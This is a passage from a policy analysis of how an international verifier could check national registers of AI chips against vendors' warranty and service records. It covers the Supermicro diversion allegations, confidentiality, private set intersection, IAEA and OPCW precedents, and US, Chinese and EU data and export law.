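The verifier could also compare the chipmaker's files with the server builder's. When a server builder returns a board to Nvidia, both companies should have its serial number, and a claim that appears in only one set of files needs explaining. Nvidia may already have received serial numbers that it could have checked against its own files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders*, a shareholder complaint quotes a former employee who says that a Supermicro executive emailed Nvidia to ask it to release chips with serial numbers linked to diverted GPUs.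 The allegation is unproven, and Supermicro denies that the executive managed its relationship with Nvidia or decided who received GPUs.

| Error | Reading the stored serial number | Cryptographic identity | Comparing the two companies' files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped serial number | Corrects it | Corrects it | Corrects it if both files list the board |
| Claim on a chip that someone else owns | Shows that the chip is still with its owner | Shows the same, with proof | May show two different customers |
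| Counterfeit part returned | May expose it if the part switches on | Exposes it if the part switches on | Misses it |
| Real label on a dummy | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it, because the sale was real |
| Real number copied onto another chip | Misses it if the stored number matches | Exposes it | Finds it only if the real chip's history conflicts |
| False customer or user | Misses it until someone looks for the chips | Misses it until someone looks for the chips | Misses it if both companies relied on the same documents |

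The last row is the relevant one in both Supermicro cases. Better identifiers make it harder to fake the presence of a chip, but they can't correct a false name that the seller's own staff helped put on the order.

### When the vendor's staff are involved

Prosecutors in the US case allege that insiders worked against the vendor's controls. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data-centre space.

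Comparing several companies' files protects against one corrupt employee, but less well against a group. The Taiwanese defendants include people from the chipmaker, the server builder, the infrastructure provider, the data centre and another local company. Those are most of the parties whose records a verifier would want to compare. Prosecutors said the group had "colluded vertically and horizontally", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

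Service logs may be less likely to be falsified than this suggests. The accused vendor employees worked in sales or management, and their alleged motive was to close sales that the rules would have blocked. The published accounts contain no allegation that anyone altered a repair log. A false repair entry would also need matching records of a shipment, a returned part and workshop work, which different people make. But a government could pressure a domestic vendor into falsifying all of these records.

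A vendor can also be unhelpful without falsifying anything, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome when a large customer is under suspicion. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to its investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Supermicro says it was responsive, and AP reports its claim that its cooperation in Taiwan led to the arrests of two former employees there. NDTV Profit reports that a call from Nvidia's general counsel to the official in charge of chip export controls ultimately led BIS to pause its investigation of Megaspeed.

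Evidence from outside the vendors' systems exposed the Taiwanese scheme. The Coast Guard came across it while investigating drug smuggling, according to UDN. When the group tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan, customs officers asked for an export permit, and false information in the application revealed the scheme. A verifier should include customs and permit records in its comparison, because the people who keep them don't work for anyone in the chain of sale. It should also choose its own auditors and inspection dates.

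The verifier could ask each vendor to send it a hash of the day's service log entries every evening. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If vendor staff later deleted a repair or replaced a customer's name, the file would no longer match its hash, and they would have to explain why. This check would not detect entries that were false when first recorded.

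## Commercial confidentiality and ways to match records without handing them over

A nightly hash of a service log doesn't reveal the log's contents, so a verifier can't match it against a declaration. Somebody has to compare the serial numbers in the log with those in the declaration, and vendors keep serial numbers alongside customers' names, addresses and fault reports. Vendors have good commercial reasons not to share these files. Some methods of comparing serial numbers disclose much less than the whole log, but each also misses some errors that the whole log would reveal.

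### What a service log gives away

A theft from Dell shows what such records contain. In April 2024 someone offered 49 million Dell customer records for sale. According to *Dell notifies customers of breach; seller “Menelik” is ShinyHunters* (Dissent, 2024), the advertised fields included names and addresses, service tags (Dell's serial numbers), shipment dates, warranty plans, and customer and order numbers. heise online's *Dell did not respond to warning about theft of customer data* reports that about 11 million of the records belonged to companies. A rival server builder could sort such a file by shipment date to see which companies would soon need new machines.

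A log for AI chips would cover far fewer customers, each buying far more. Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers in its accounts. In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia says only that three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year. Nvidia's service files would come close to identifying those customers.

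The log would also show how a customer built its cluster. Repair tickets for GPUs, switches and drives show which generation of each the customer runs and in roughly what proportion, and installation dates show when a new cluster came into use. A competing AI developer could use this to guess when the customer's next large training run would start. Some tickets would also list the application that was running when the GPU failed.

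Other chipmakers would be most interested in defect rates. If a log shows 300 returns, anyone who knows that the fleet has 10,000 chips can work out a 3% replacement rate and quote it to the vendor's customers. Published figures rest on so little data (six replaced chips in the Delta studies) that a vendor's own rate would be new information. But a verifier needs the same rate to estimate a stock of chips from warranty claims.

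Returns can affect share prices. In July 2008 Nvidia announced a charge of $150 million to $200 million for faulty laptop graphics chips, and its shares lost about 30% the next day. It cut its sales forecast at the same time, so the defect wasn't the only cause of the fall. An official who saw returns rise in the weeks before such an announcement could trade on that information or pass it to someone else who would.

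### What vendors' terms allow

Some vendors let the public check a serial number, but only one at a time. MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and graphics cards, has a tool that tells shoppers whether its authorised distributors imported a product into their country. The terms in MSI's *Official Product Serial Number Validation* ban automated and bulk queries, "competitive intelligence gathering", and the use of false serial numbers to probe MSI's databases. They warn that misusing MSI's import and distribution information may amount to theft of trade secrets. MSI may also limit how often a visitor can use the tool, and may log every query.

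The Dell theft is a good argument for such limits. In ITPro's *Dell hacker claims they had access to systems for nearly three weeks*, the hacker says he registered as a Dell partner, guessed service tags at more than 5,000 requests a minute, and made nearly 50 million requests before Dell noticed. A verifier's queries for a register of 100,000 chips would look much the same to a vendor's security staff, so the verifier would need its own agreement with the vendor and its own access to the system.

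Confidentiality clauses in supply and support contracts are a bigger obstacle, because they protect the customer as well as the vendor. Typically, the vendor may use what it learns about a customer only to perform the contract, and may share it only with staff and subcontractors who need it and accept the same duty. The usual exceptions cover information that is already public and disclosures that a court or regulator orders. A vendor that voluntarily gave its log to a verifier would therefore probably breach many contracts.

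Confidentiality clauses often require the vendor to warn the customer before it obeys an order to disclose. That is reasonable in a commercial lawsuit, but in an inspection it would alert an operator with hidden chips that the vendor's records were about to be compared with its declaration. An agreement could require vendors to add a standard clause that lets them disclose records to the verifier without warning the customer each time. If support contracts last three years, as the support included with a DGX does, the new clause would take about three years to reach every customer under support.

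### What the accounts already show

Companies that sell shares in the United States publish how much money they have set aside for warranty repairs, so investors can already see one summary of the log. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia's warranty liability, which also covers estimated product returns, was $2,938 million. The table shows this liability over four quarters. The April rows are the half-year figures in Nvidia's report minus the July quarter's figures.

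| Quarter ending | Added to the liability ($m) | Used for claims ($m) | Balance at the end ($m) | Revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 870 | 80 | 2,080 | 44.1 |
| July 2025 | 220 | 156 | 2,144 | 46.7 |
| April 2026 | 329 | 188 | 2,948 | 81.6 |
| July 2026 | 391 | 401 | 2,938 | 96.2 |

These were the latest figures when Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its next report (Combs, *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*, 2026). Independent directors were investigating matters that included possible export-control violations, and Nvidia was reviewing some shipments of controlled products again. *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that Nvidia had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls but said they had caused no misstatements in earlier accounts.

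The warranty liability is an unreliable measure of how many chips are in use or how often they break. OpenCapital's *Standard and Extended Product Warranty Accrual*, a data page for investors, says an increase "may suggest declining product quality". But between July 2025 and July 2026 the balance rose by 37% while quarterly revenue rose by 106%, so the liability shrank relative to sales. Additions to the liability fell from $870 million to $220 million between two quarters with nearly the same revenue, probably because managers had revised their estimate of future repairs. Money used for claims more than doubled between April and July 2026, although the number of chips in the world certainly did not.

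Converting dollars into chips is even less reliable. Suppose Nvidia spent all of the $401 million used in the July quarter on replacing GPU boards. If each replacement cost $30,000, about the price of an H100, that would be 13,000 boards. If each cost $3,000, because Nvidia counts what a board costs to make or repairs the old one, it would be 134,000. Replacing 13,000 boards a quarter at a rate of 2% a year would imply a stock of about 2.7 million chips, while replacing 134,000 at 0.8% would imply 67 million. Some of the money went on switches and other products, and the total covers every country, so a verifier could not compare it with a national declaration.

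The geographical figures have a similar problem. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

### Four ways to share a log

The simplest design is for vendors to hand over all their records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes this for production and sales. Chipmakers would report volumes, specifications and sales records to an international body, and inspectors would compare them with factory logs, shipping documents and cloud companies' purchases. Adding service logs would be a small step technically, but the body would then hold all the information that vendors most want to protect.

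In a second design, an auditor bound to secrecy reads both the vendor's log and the register and reports only the mismatches the records can't explain. At the earlier site, the vendor sold 1,012 chips, the operator declared 1,000, and 30 failed and were replaced. The auditor could use the return log to explain 60 of the 72 discrepancies and report only the remaining 12 serial numbers. The verifier would never see the other 1,000 or the repair history. Vendors already accept something similar when the firms that audit their accounts test samples of warranty claims under a duty of confidentiality.

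A computer could also take the auditor's place. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre trusted by both sides could re-run part of an AI workload and report only whether the operator had described it correctly. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" for similar checks. Comparing two lists of serial numbers needs far less computing, so one laptop that both sides had inspected might be enough, and they could erase it afterwards.

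The third design is a service that answers yes or no about one serial number at a time. It is the closest to what vendors already run. AMD names third-party audits as a use of its own lookup, though that lookup covers only manufacturing. An inspector who finds a chip in an undeclared warehouse could ask whether the vendor sold it to a particular customer, and could test a declaration by asking about a random sample of its entries. But an inspector needs a chip's serial number to ask about it, so the service would miss chips that the operator left out and the inspector hasn't found.

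The vendor can keep most of its list private if it first commits to the contents. It would publish a hash of each entry combined with a random secret number, so that nobody can guess the entry from the hash. The verifier would then pick 300 positions at random, and the vendor would reveal only those entries and their secret numbers. The verifier can check each one against its published hash and then look for the serial number in the register. If the list has 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing from the register, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, and the vendor reveals 0.3% of the list.

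The fourth design shares only totals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines this approach with a detailed registry. Chip producers and resellers would report each transfer, while allied governments would share limited, aggregated information about their data centres. For the site above, the vendor would report a total of 1,012 chips, while the operator declared 1,000. An operator that knew this was the only check could close the gap by adding 12 invented entries to its declaration.

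The table shows what each design would find, assuming that the vendor's files contain serial numbers and are honest.

| Error in the declaration | Whole log | Secret auditor | Yes-or-no answers | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register not updated after repairs | Finds and explains it | Finds and explains it | Finds it if the vendor also says which chips came back | Miss it |
| Chips left out | Finds each one | Finds each one | Miss them, unless an inspector finds the chip or the vendor commits to its list | Show the gap if no false entries fill it |
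| Invented entries | Finds each one | Finds each one | Find those the verifier asks about | Show them only if they exceed the chips left out |
| Working chips reported as failed and kept | Finds them if returns are logged | Finds them if returns are logged | Find a chip only if someone asks about it | Show replacements exceeding returns |
| Chips bought through another company | Finds them across all vendors and registers | Finds them only if the auditor sees all vendors and registers | Miss them | May show a gap in the national total |
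| Chips sold but left in the register | Misses them | Misses them | Miss them | Miss them |

The auditor finds nearly everything that could be found from the whole log and, in this example, discloses about one entry in 80. But everyone has to trust the auditor.

### Matching lists that neither side can read

Cryptography can do part of the auditor's job, but hashing the serial numbers doesn't protect the vendor, because serial numbers are short. In this method, the vendor hashes every serial number and sends the hashes to the verifier, who hashes the register in the same way and looks for matches. A seven-character code of letters and digits has about 78 billion possible values, and one gaming graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The verifier could hash every possible code in about four seconds and read the whole list. A 13-digit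 number would take about eight minutes, or less if the serial numbers follow a pattern. Adding a secret number to each serial number before hashing doesn't help, because both sides need to know it for their hashes to match.

Private set intersection solves this problem. As *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) defines it, two parties compute which items their lists share without revealing anything else about the remaining items. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives a simple version for one item each, using homomorphic encryption, which lets people do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the verifier has serial number x and the vendor has y:

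1. The verifier encrypts x and sends it to the vendor, which can't read it.
2. The vendor subtracts y from the encrypted number, multiplies the result by a random number, and sends it back.
3. The verifier decrypts the answer. If it is zero, the serial numbers are the same. Otherwise the verifier gets a random-looking number.

With ordinary whole numbers, the last step would leak a little, because the answer would be a multiple of the difference between x and y. Real systems therefore use arithmetic that wraps around a very large prime. To check x against a list, the vendor multiplies the differences between x and each entry, and the product is zero if any entry matches. An inspector who found a suspicious server could then ask whether a vendor had sold it without revealing which server it was, which would avoid the risk of a warning reaching the customer.

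For two long lists, an older and faster method based on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange works better. Each side encrypts with its own secret power, and the order doesn't matter, because raising a number to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3. Here is a toy version, in which every result is the remainder after dividing by 23:

1. Both sides hash their serial numbers with the same public function. Say that one chip, which is on both lists, becomes 2.
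2. The vendor raises it to its secret power, 3, and sends the result, 8.
3. The verifier raises 8 to its own secret power, 5, and returns the result, 16. It also sends its own entry for the chip, which is 2 to the power 5, or 9.
4. The vendor raises 9 to the power 3 and gets 16. The two values are equal, so the chip is on both lists. A different chip, whose hash was 4, would have ended up as 3.

In practice the prime has hundreds of digits, or the software uses an equivalent method on elliptic curves. Guessing serial numbers no longer works, because nobody can test a guess without the other side's secret power. The verifier shuffles its entries before sending them, so the vendor can't learn anything from their order.

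It matters which side learns the result. If the verifier does, it sees which 970 of its 1,000 register entries are on the vendor's current list. It also sees that the list has 1,012 entries, so 42 are unmatched, but the protocol hides which ones because they are outside the overlap. The 12 undeclared chips are among those 42. If the vendor learns the result instead, it knows which chips its customer hasn't declared. It could pass on only those serial numbers, but it could also keep quiet or warn the customer.

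A variant called private intersection-sum reveals even less. *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023) explains that the parties learn only how many items match and the sum of the numbers attached to the matching items. The vendor could list every chip it has supplied to the site, attaching a 1 to those returned as faulty and a 0 to the rest. In the example, the verifier would learn that all 1,000 register entries match and that the sum is 30. It would then know that 30 entries were out of date because of repairs, but not which chips had failed.

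Companies have used these methods on much larger lists than a chip agreement would need. Google's Password Checkup lets people find out whether their username and password have been stolen, without revealing them to Google or seeing the rest of its database. Google researchers reported in 2019 that nearly 670,000 people had used it to check 21 million logins against more than four billion stolen credentials. Google has also used intersection-sum to help advertisers measure how many people who saw an advertisement later bought something. Nvidia shipped about four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and matching two lists of that many serial numbers would probably take one processor core less than half an hour.

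The protocol doesn't check whether either list is true. If a government pressed a domestic vendor to leave out 5,000 chips, the comparison would still run normally and the chips would stay hidden. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* notes that even versions secure against a dishonest participant may let that participant add made-up entries. If the possible entries are few enough to list, a participant could submit all of them and learn the other side's entire list. A government could do this by filling its register with every plausible serial number. A cap on the number of entries would stop the crudest form of this, since a country that declares 100,000 chips has no reason to submit ten million entries.

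That paper's remedy is to use a Merkle tree to check each side's entries before the comparison. A Merkle tree is a structure of hashes that commits someone to a long list through one short code and lets them later prove that an item was on the list without showing the others. If vendors committed their nightly hashes this way and brought only committed entries to the comparison, they couldn't edit the list after learning what the verifier was looking for. Chips that were never logged would still be missing from the comparison.

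Hashing also removes the verifier's best way to catch clerical errors, which is to look for near matches, because the hash of a mistyped serial number looks unrelated to the hash of the real one. The vendor would have to reveal its unmatched entries to clear up the false alarms, so it matters even more here that serial numbers are copied electronically rather than typed.

### How the IAEA and the OPCW protect company information

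Both agencies have protected company secrets for decades through rules and staff discipline, with little use of cryptography. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets learned on the job. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to request only the minimum information it needs. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna. The Additional Protocol adds a stricter confidentiality system, which the agency's board approves and reviews, and lets states restrict inspectors' access where they might see commercially sensitive information.

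Reading sensitive documents on site would suit vendors well, because an auditor could compare a register with the service log at the vendor's office and take away only the list of mismatches. The auditor would have to make sure that the log was the real one, and the nightly hashes would help with that.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected, and gives staff access only if they need it for their work. Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave. A Confidentiality Commission settles disputes between states and the organisation over breaches. But under the annex the OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose secret leaks may be able to sue only the person who leaked it. Member states also routinely receive one another's declarations,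 including those that cover private industry.

No leak of a company's trade secrets from the IAEA or the OPCW appears to be publicly known, although companies may not always find out about a leak and have little reason to publicise one. Both agencies have had other breaches. In 2012 hackers posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA, taken from an old server. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over an investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria. These cases involved politics and espionage, and a register of the world's AI chips would attract the same people.

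### Vendors' objections and a verifier's replies

No vendor seems to have commented publicly on sharing its service logs with an arms-control body, so their objections can only be inferred from their behavior. Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the Shanghai rack, but within days it said publicly that the buyer was a Malaysian customer. Vendors may be much more willing to answer a narrow question about one machine than to share a log.

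The first objection to letting a verifier use warranty records would probably be that customers will leave. They would have nowhere to go if the rules bound every vendor of advanced chips, but that depends on the agreement including all the major producing countries. Customers who stay might also stop asking for repairs, since spares are cheap enough that even honest operators with secrets to protect might switch to them. The logs would then become less complete. Advance replacement of a $30,000 board is still worth a lot to most operators, so the loss of records might be small, but it would be concentrated among the operators that a verifier most wants to see.

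Vendors reasonably fear leaks to rivals. The Dell theft shows that they already lose this information without any treaty, but also how much harm one copy of all vendors' logs could do. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate both information and power. Verification should therefore avoid creating that copy. If an auditor reports only 12 serial numbers to the verifier's office, the office can't leak the other thousand.

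Intelligence services are a harder problem. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq, which gave other governments a lasting reason to distrust inspectors. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would receive everything unfiltered, so they would not need such spying. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, as a precedent for exchanging sensitive locations. Under it, Washington and Moscow gave each other coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. But each government gave up its own secrets in return for the other's, whereas a server builder would give up its customers' secrets and get nothing back.

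Reporting only mismatches would reduce what the two governments receive, but the mismatches are also the entries that matter most to a spy. If an agreement exempted some military chips from declaration, every exempt chip would appear as one that the vendor sold and nobody declared. The mismatches would outline the exempt programme, including its suppliers and perhaps its addresses. Negotiators could let the auditor hold a list of exempt serial numbers and remove them before reporting. The other side would have to trust that this list contained only exempt chips, so it would want at least a limit on its length.

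## Whose law governs the records

On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian officials want the names so they can create entries in a public registry and notice when hardware leaves the country again.

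The request followed an American rule that took effect on 19 November. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the US export-control system. Malaysia could face these penalties over shipments that its customs officers never noticed.

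Each company in the chain of sale knows some of the names, and BIS can demand records from many of these companies. Private contracts discourage the companies from sharing the names, and federal statutes restrict BIS's ability to share them. Malaysia wouldn't need anyone's permission to order the data centres on its territory to report their chips, but it would need an outside list to find those that didn't comply.

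Giving a country an outside list of chips can also undermine a later check of its register. If the United States sent Malaysia the serial numbers and Malaysia copied them into its register, the register would match the vendors' files even if half the chips had gone to China. A list of importers' names would do less harm, because Malaysia would still have to ask each importer which chips it had. A chip agreement could also require a country to file its register before it sees any vendor's serial numbers.

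### How long American exporters keep records

US law already makes exporters keep much of what a verifier would want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention* rule requires them to keep records for five years from the export, from any reexport, transfer or diversion they know about, or from the end of the transaction, whichever is latest. According to C.H. Robinson's *Recent Trade & Tariff Perspectives*, these records include correspondence, contracts and books of account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* separately requires every party to an export to keep its shipping documents for five years.

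If a vendor exported an H100 in December 2022 and the transaction ended that month, it could legally destroy the file in December 2027. If someone diverted the chip in 2026 and the vendor found out, it would have to keep the file until 2031. If the vendor never found out, it could still destroy the file in December 2027, along with the evidence of the diversion.

BIS can stop this loss by sending each large vendor a letter asking for the sales and return files of the earliest H100s. Once BIS or another government agency has asked for a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission. BIS could send the letters well before any agreement exists.

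US export record-keeping rules probably cover only part of a service log. A replacement GPU sent abroad is an export, so the rules cover its paperwork, but an engineer who fixes a fault over the phone may create no record that the vendor has to keep. Sales inside the United States are not exports, so the rules do little to preserve records of the chips in American data centres, which other countries would most want to check.

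### Repairs to diverted machines

The export regulations also limit which repairs vendors can do. General Prohibition Ten makes it illegal to service an item when the vendor knows that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a vendor can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

A repair request can give the vendor this knowledge. If someone in Shenzhen asks for help with a server that the vendor sold to Singapore, the vendor has good reason to refuse. But the prohibition doesn't require the vendor to report the request, so an agreement would have to add that duty.

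In guidance earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China, but it did not require anyone to stop servicing their existing servers, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. However, BIS now maintains that its older licence requirement has always covered chips exported for a data centre that rents more than half its computing power to such a company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. On that reading, some of the servers that vendors regularly repair were exported to Southeast Asia illegally.

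Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about these earlier deployments contestable. Cautious vendors might still stop repairs until lawyers or courts settle the question, which would make their return logs less complete in the region where U.S. officials worry most about diversion.

### What BIS may do with vendors' files

Under 50 U.S.C. 4820, the Commerce Department can "require, inspect, and obtain" books, records and any other information from anyone subject to the export-control law. It can also issue subpoenas, which federal courts enforce. The department could therefore obtain a vendor's service log today to enforce export controls. A vendor might challenge a demand made only to check Malaysia's declaration for a treaty body, because that would be a different purpose.

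Paragraph (h) of the same section requires the government to withhold export-control information from public disclosure, including licence applications, required reports and evidence from investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Federal enforcement agencies must share relevant information with one another, and other agencies can receive it case by case. Congress can also see it, and a full committee can vote to release confidential material if it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

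The paragraph has no exception for foreign governments or treaty bodies. It may not need one if "public disclosure" has its ordinary meaning, because a confidential list sent to Malaysia's customs office would not be public. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly concluded that an earlier statute stopped Commerce from disclosing information to the public but not to other federal agencies. That opinion did not concern foreign governments, and its reasoning may not extend to them.

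Officials would also have to consider the Trade Secrets Act, the U.S. Code section titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information in ways "not authorized by law". The protected information includes a company's identity, operations and sources of income. A list of Nvidia's buyers would almost certainly qualify, and an official who sent it without authority would risk dismissal and up to a year in prison.

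The Commerce Department has withheld this kind of list before. In a case published by Justia, it refused to name the holders of export licences under the earlier statute, arguing that it had promised confidentiality and that the names, combined with other information, could reveal competitively significant facts.

A national-interest decision by the Secretary would probably give officials the authority they need, but the Secretary could refuse the next request. Congress has written more reliable exceptions elsewhere. Another national-security provision in the U.S. Code allows officials to share protected information with the government of an "ally or partner". The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Its section titled *Confidentiality of information* has an express exception for the convention's Technical Secretariat, the staff of the OPCW. A chip agreement could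 copy this exception almost word for word.

None of these confidentiality rules binds Nvidia. A vendor that gave its own list to Malaysia would have to worry about its contracts and how its customers would react.

Paragraph (h) also protects information that the government receives under a treaty, so journalists couldn't use a freedom-of-information request to obtain another country's chip declaration. Congressional committees could still see it, which a Chinese or Taiwanese company would want to know before its files went to Washington.

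### Reports and customer checks under the November rule

The 19 November rule gives BIS new information, mostly about buyers and users. It is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and has two main parts that affect a chip declaration.

One part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review (2026) lists what each report must contain:

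- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export-control classification, product name and stock code
- the total processing performance, quantity and transaction date

Exporters don't have to report serial numbers. If 720 chips went to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary in November, a verifier could check that Malaysia had declared 720, but not whether those 720 were still there or had been replaced by other chips. Adding a field for serial numbers would be a small change, and anyone can propose it during the comment period.

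Exporters must file by the first business day of the following month, so the first reports were due on 1 December, the day Johari spoke. For shipments after 19 November, BIS should now be receiving something close to the list he wanted. Licence applications should cover buyers without an American parent. BIS may have much less on earlier shipments, because many chips went to Malaysia without a licence and some servers never passed through the United States.

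The licence requirement also affects repairs, since a replacement GPU sent to Malaysia is another export. The regulations have long had an exception for one-for-one replacement of parts, provided that the old part is destroyed or promptly returned. According to National Law Review, several licence exceptions remain available in some circumstances. If the replacement exception is one of them, vendors can keep sending replacements without telling BIS about each one, but an operator that keeps its failed boards might lose the exception. If it isn't, each replacement may need a licence, which would slow repairs but create an official record of them.

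The other part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this is about 758 H100s, or four racks of the kind found in Shanghai. The threshold is about 47 times the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and it counts only the capacity that these companies use.

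To show that it didn't know about such use, an exporter must obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls those customers, and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the concern before the sale. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that sellers must tell recipients that later changes in use may require permission.

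These files would help a verifier learn what a data centre was doing, but they describe its tenants and would not show that a chip had been removed from the building. The rule also tests the reach of American law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, and supported a bill that would have expanded its power. A court might therefore limit the new duties.

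### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require better evidence of where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress had not passed that bill by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

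The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In the version a House committee approved in March, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would be one way to comply. Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators could move incriminating hardware before a scheduled audit, and argues for random or short-notice visits.

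An inventory that listed serial numbers would be more useful to a verifier than a warranty file, because someone would have looked at the chips recently. But the results would go to the vendor or the US government, so the same confidentiality rules would apply unless Congress added an exception.

### China's bar on giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business.

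The law doesn't define a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. An international verifier that China had joined would arguably not be foreign, and it would have no power to prosecute anyone. But under the draft treaty, the verifier would pass everything it received to the American government, which includes BIS. So a Chinese vendor's lawyers would probably advise it to ask for approval before sharing records.

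Other Chinese rules apply no matter who receives the data. Companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. Under 2024 rules, which regulations in force since January 2025 largely preserve, companies can assume their data isn't in this category unless the authorities have told them or published a notice. The government could therefore add AI chip service logs to the category by publishing a single notice. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised fines for some serious security failures to as much as 10 million yuan, which gives companies another reason to be careful. China's Export Control Law of 2020 forbids sending export-control information abroad if it could endanger national security.

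A treaty could remove most of these obstacles. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined, so Beijing could agree in a treaty to give standing approval for the verifier's queries. China already accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has had an Additional Protocol with the IAEA since 2002, although that protocol covers less than those of states without nuclear weapons.

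A dispute over company accounts shows that Beijing can change its position when it wants to. For years China blocked American regulators from inspecting the audit files of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress then passed a law in 2020 that threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading the files of two audit firms. In December the US regulator said it had received complete access for the first time. But China faced a specific and costly threat in that case, and a chip agreement might not include one.

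These rules affect Huawei and Lenovo differently. Huawei designs AI chips in China and sells most of them there, so it probably keeps nearly all the relevant service records there. A verifier would need Chinese approval for the whole log, and even then the check would depend on a domestic vendor that the government can pressure.

Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, sells servers around the world. Article 36 depends on where data is stored, so it doesn't cover a log that Lenovo keeps only in the United States. If Lenovo keeps copies in both China and the United States, the verifier could ask for the American one. Records of Lenovo's customers in China are more likely to be only in China, so a verifier might have good access to Lenovo's records about servers in Malaysia and none to its records about servers in China.

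### European rules on transfers

The European Union protects the people named in a service log and the company that owns the log under different laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the names, email addresses and phone numbers of engineers who open support tickets, but not a serial number linked only to a company. Deleting the personal details before sharing the log would remove almost nothing a verifier needs from a server builder, though a technician's name might help to confirm a site visit.

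If personal data is needed, a court order or administrative decision from outside the EU demanding it is generally enforceable under Article 48 of the GDPR only if it is based on an international agreement. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a similar rule for cloud providers that hold non-personal data in the EU. That rule could matter if a server builder keeps its service log with a cloud provider.

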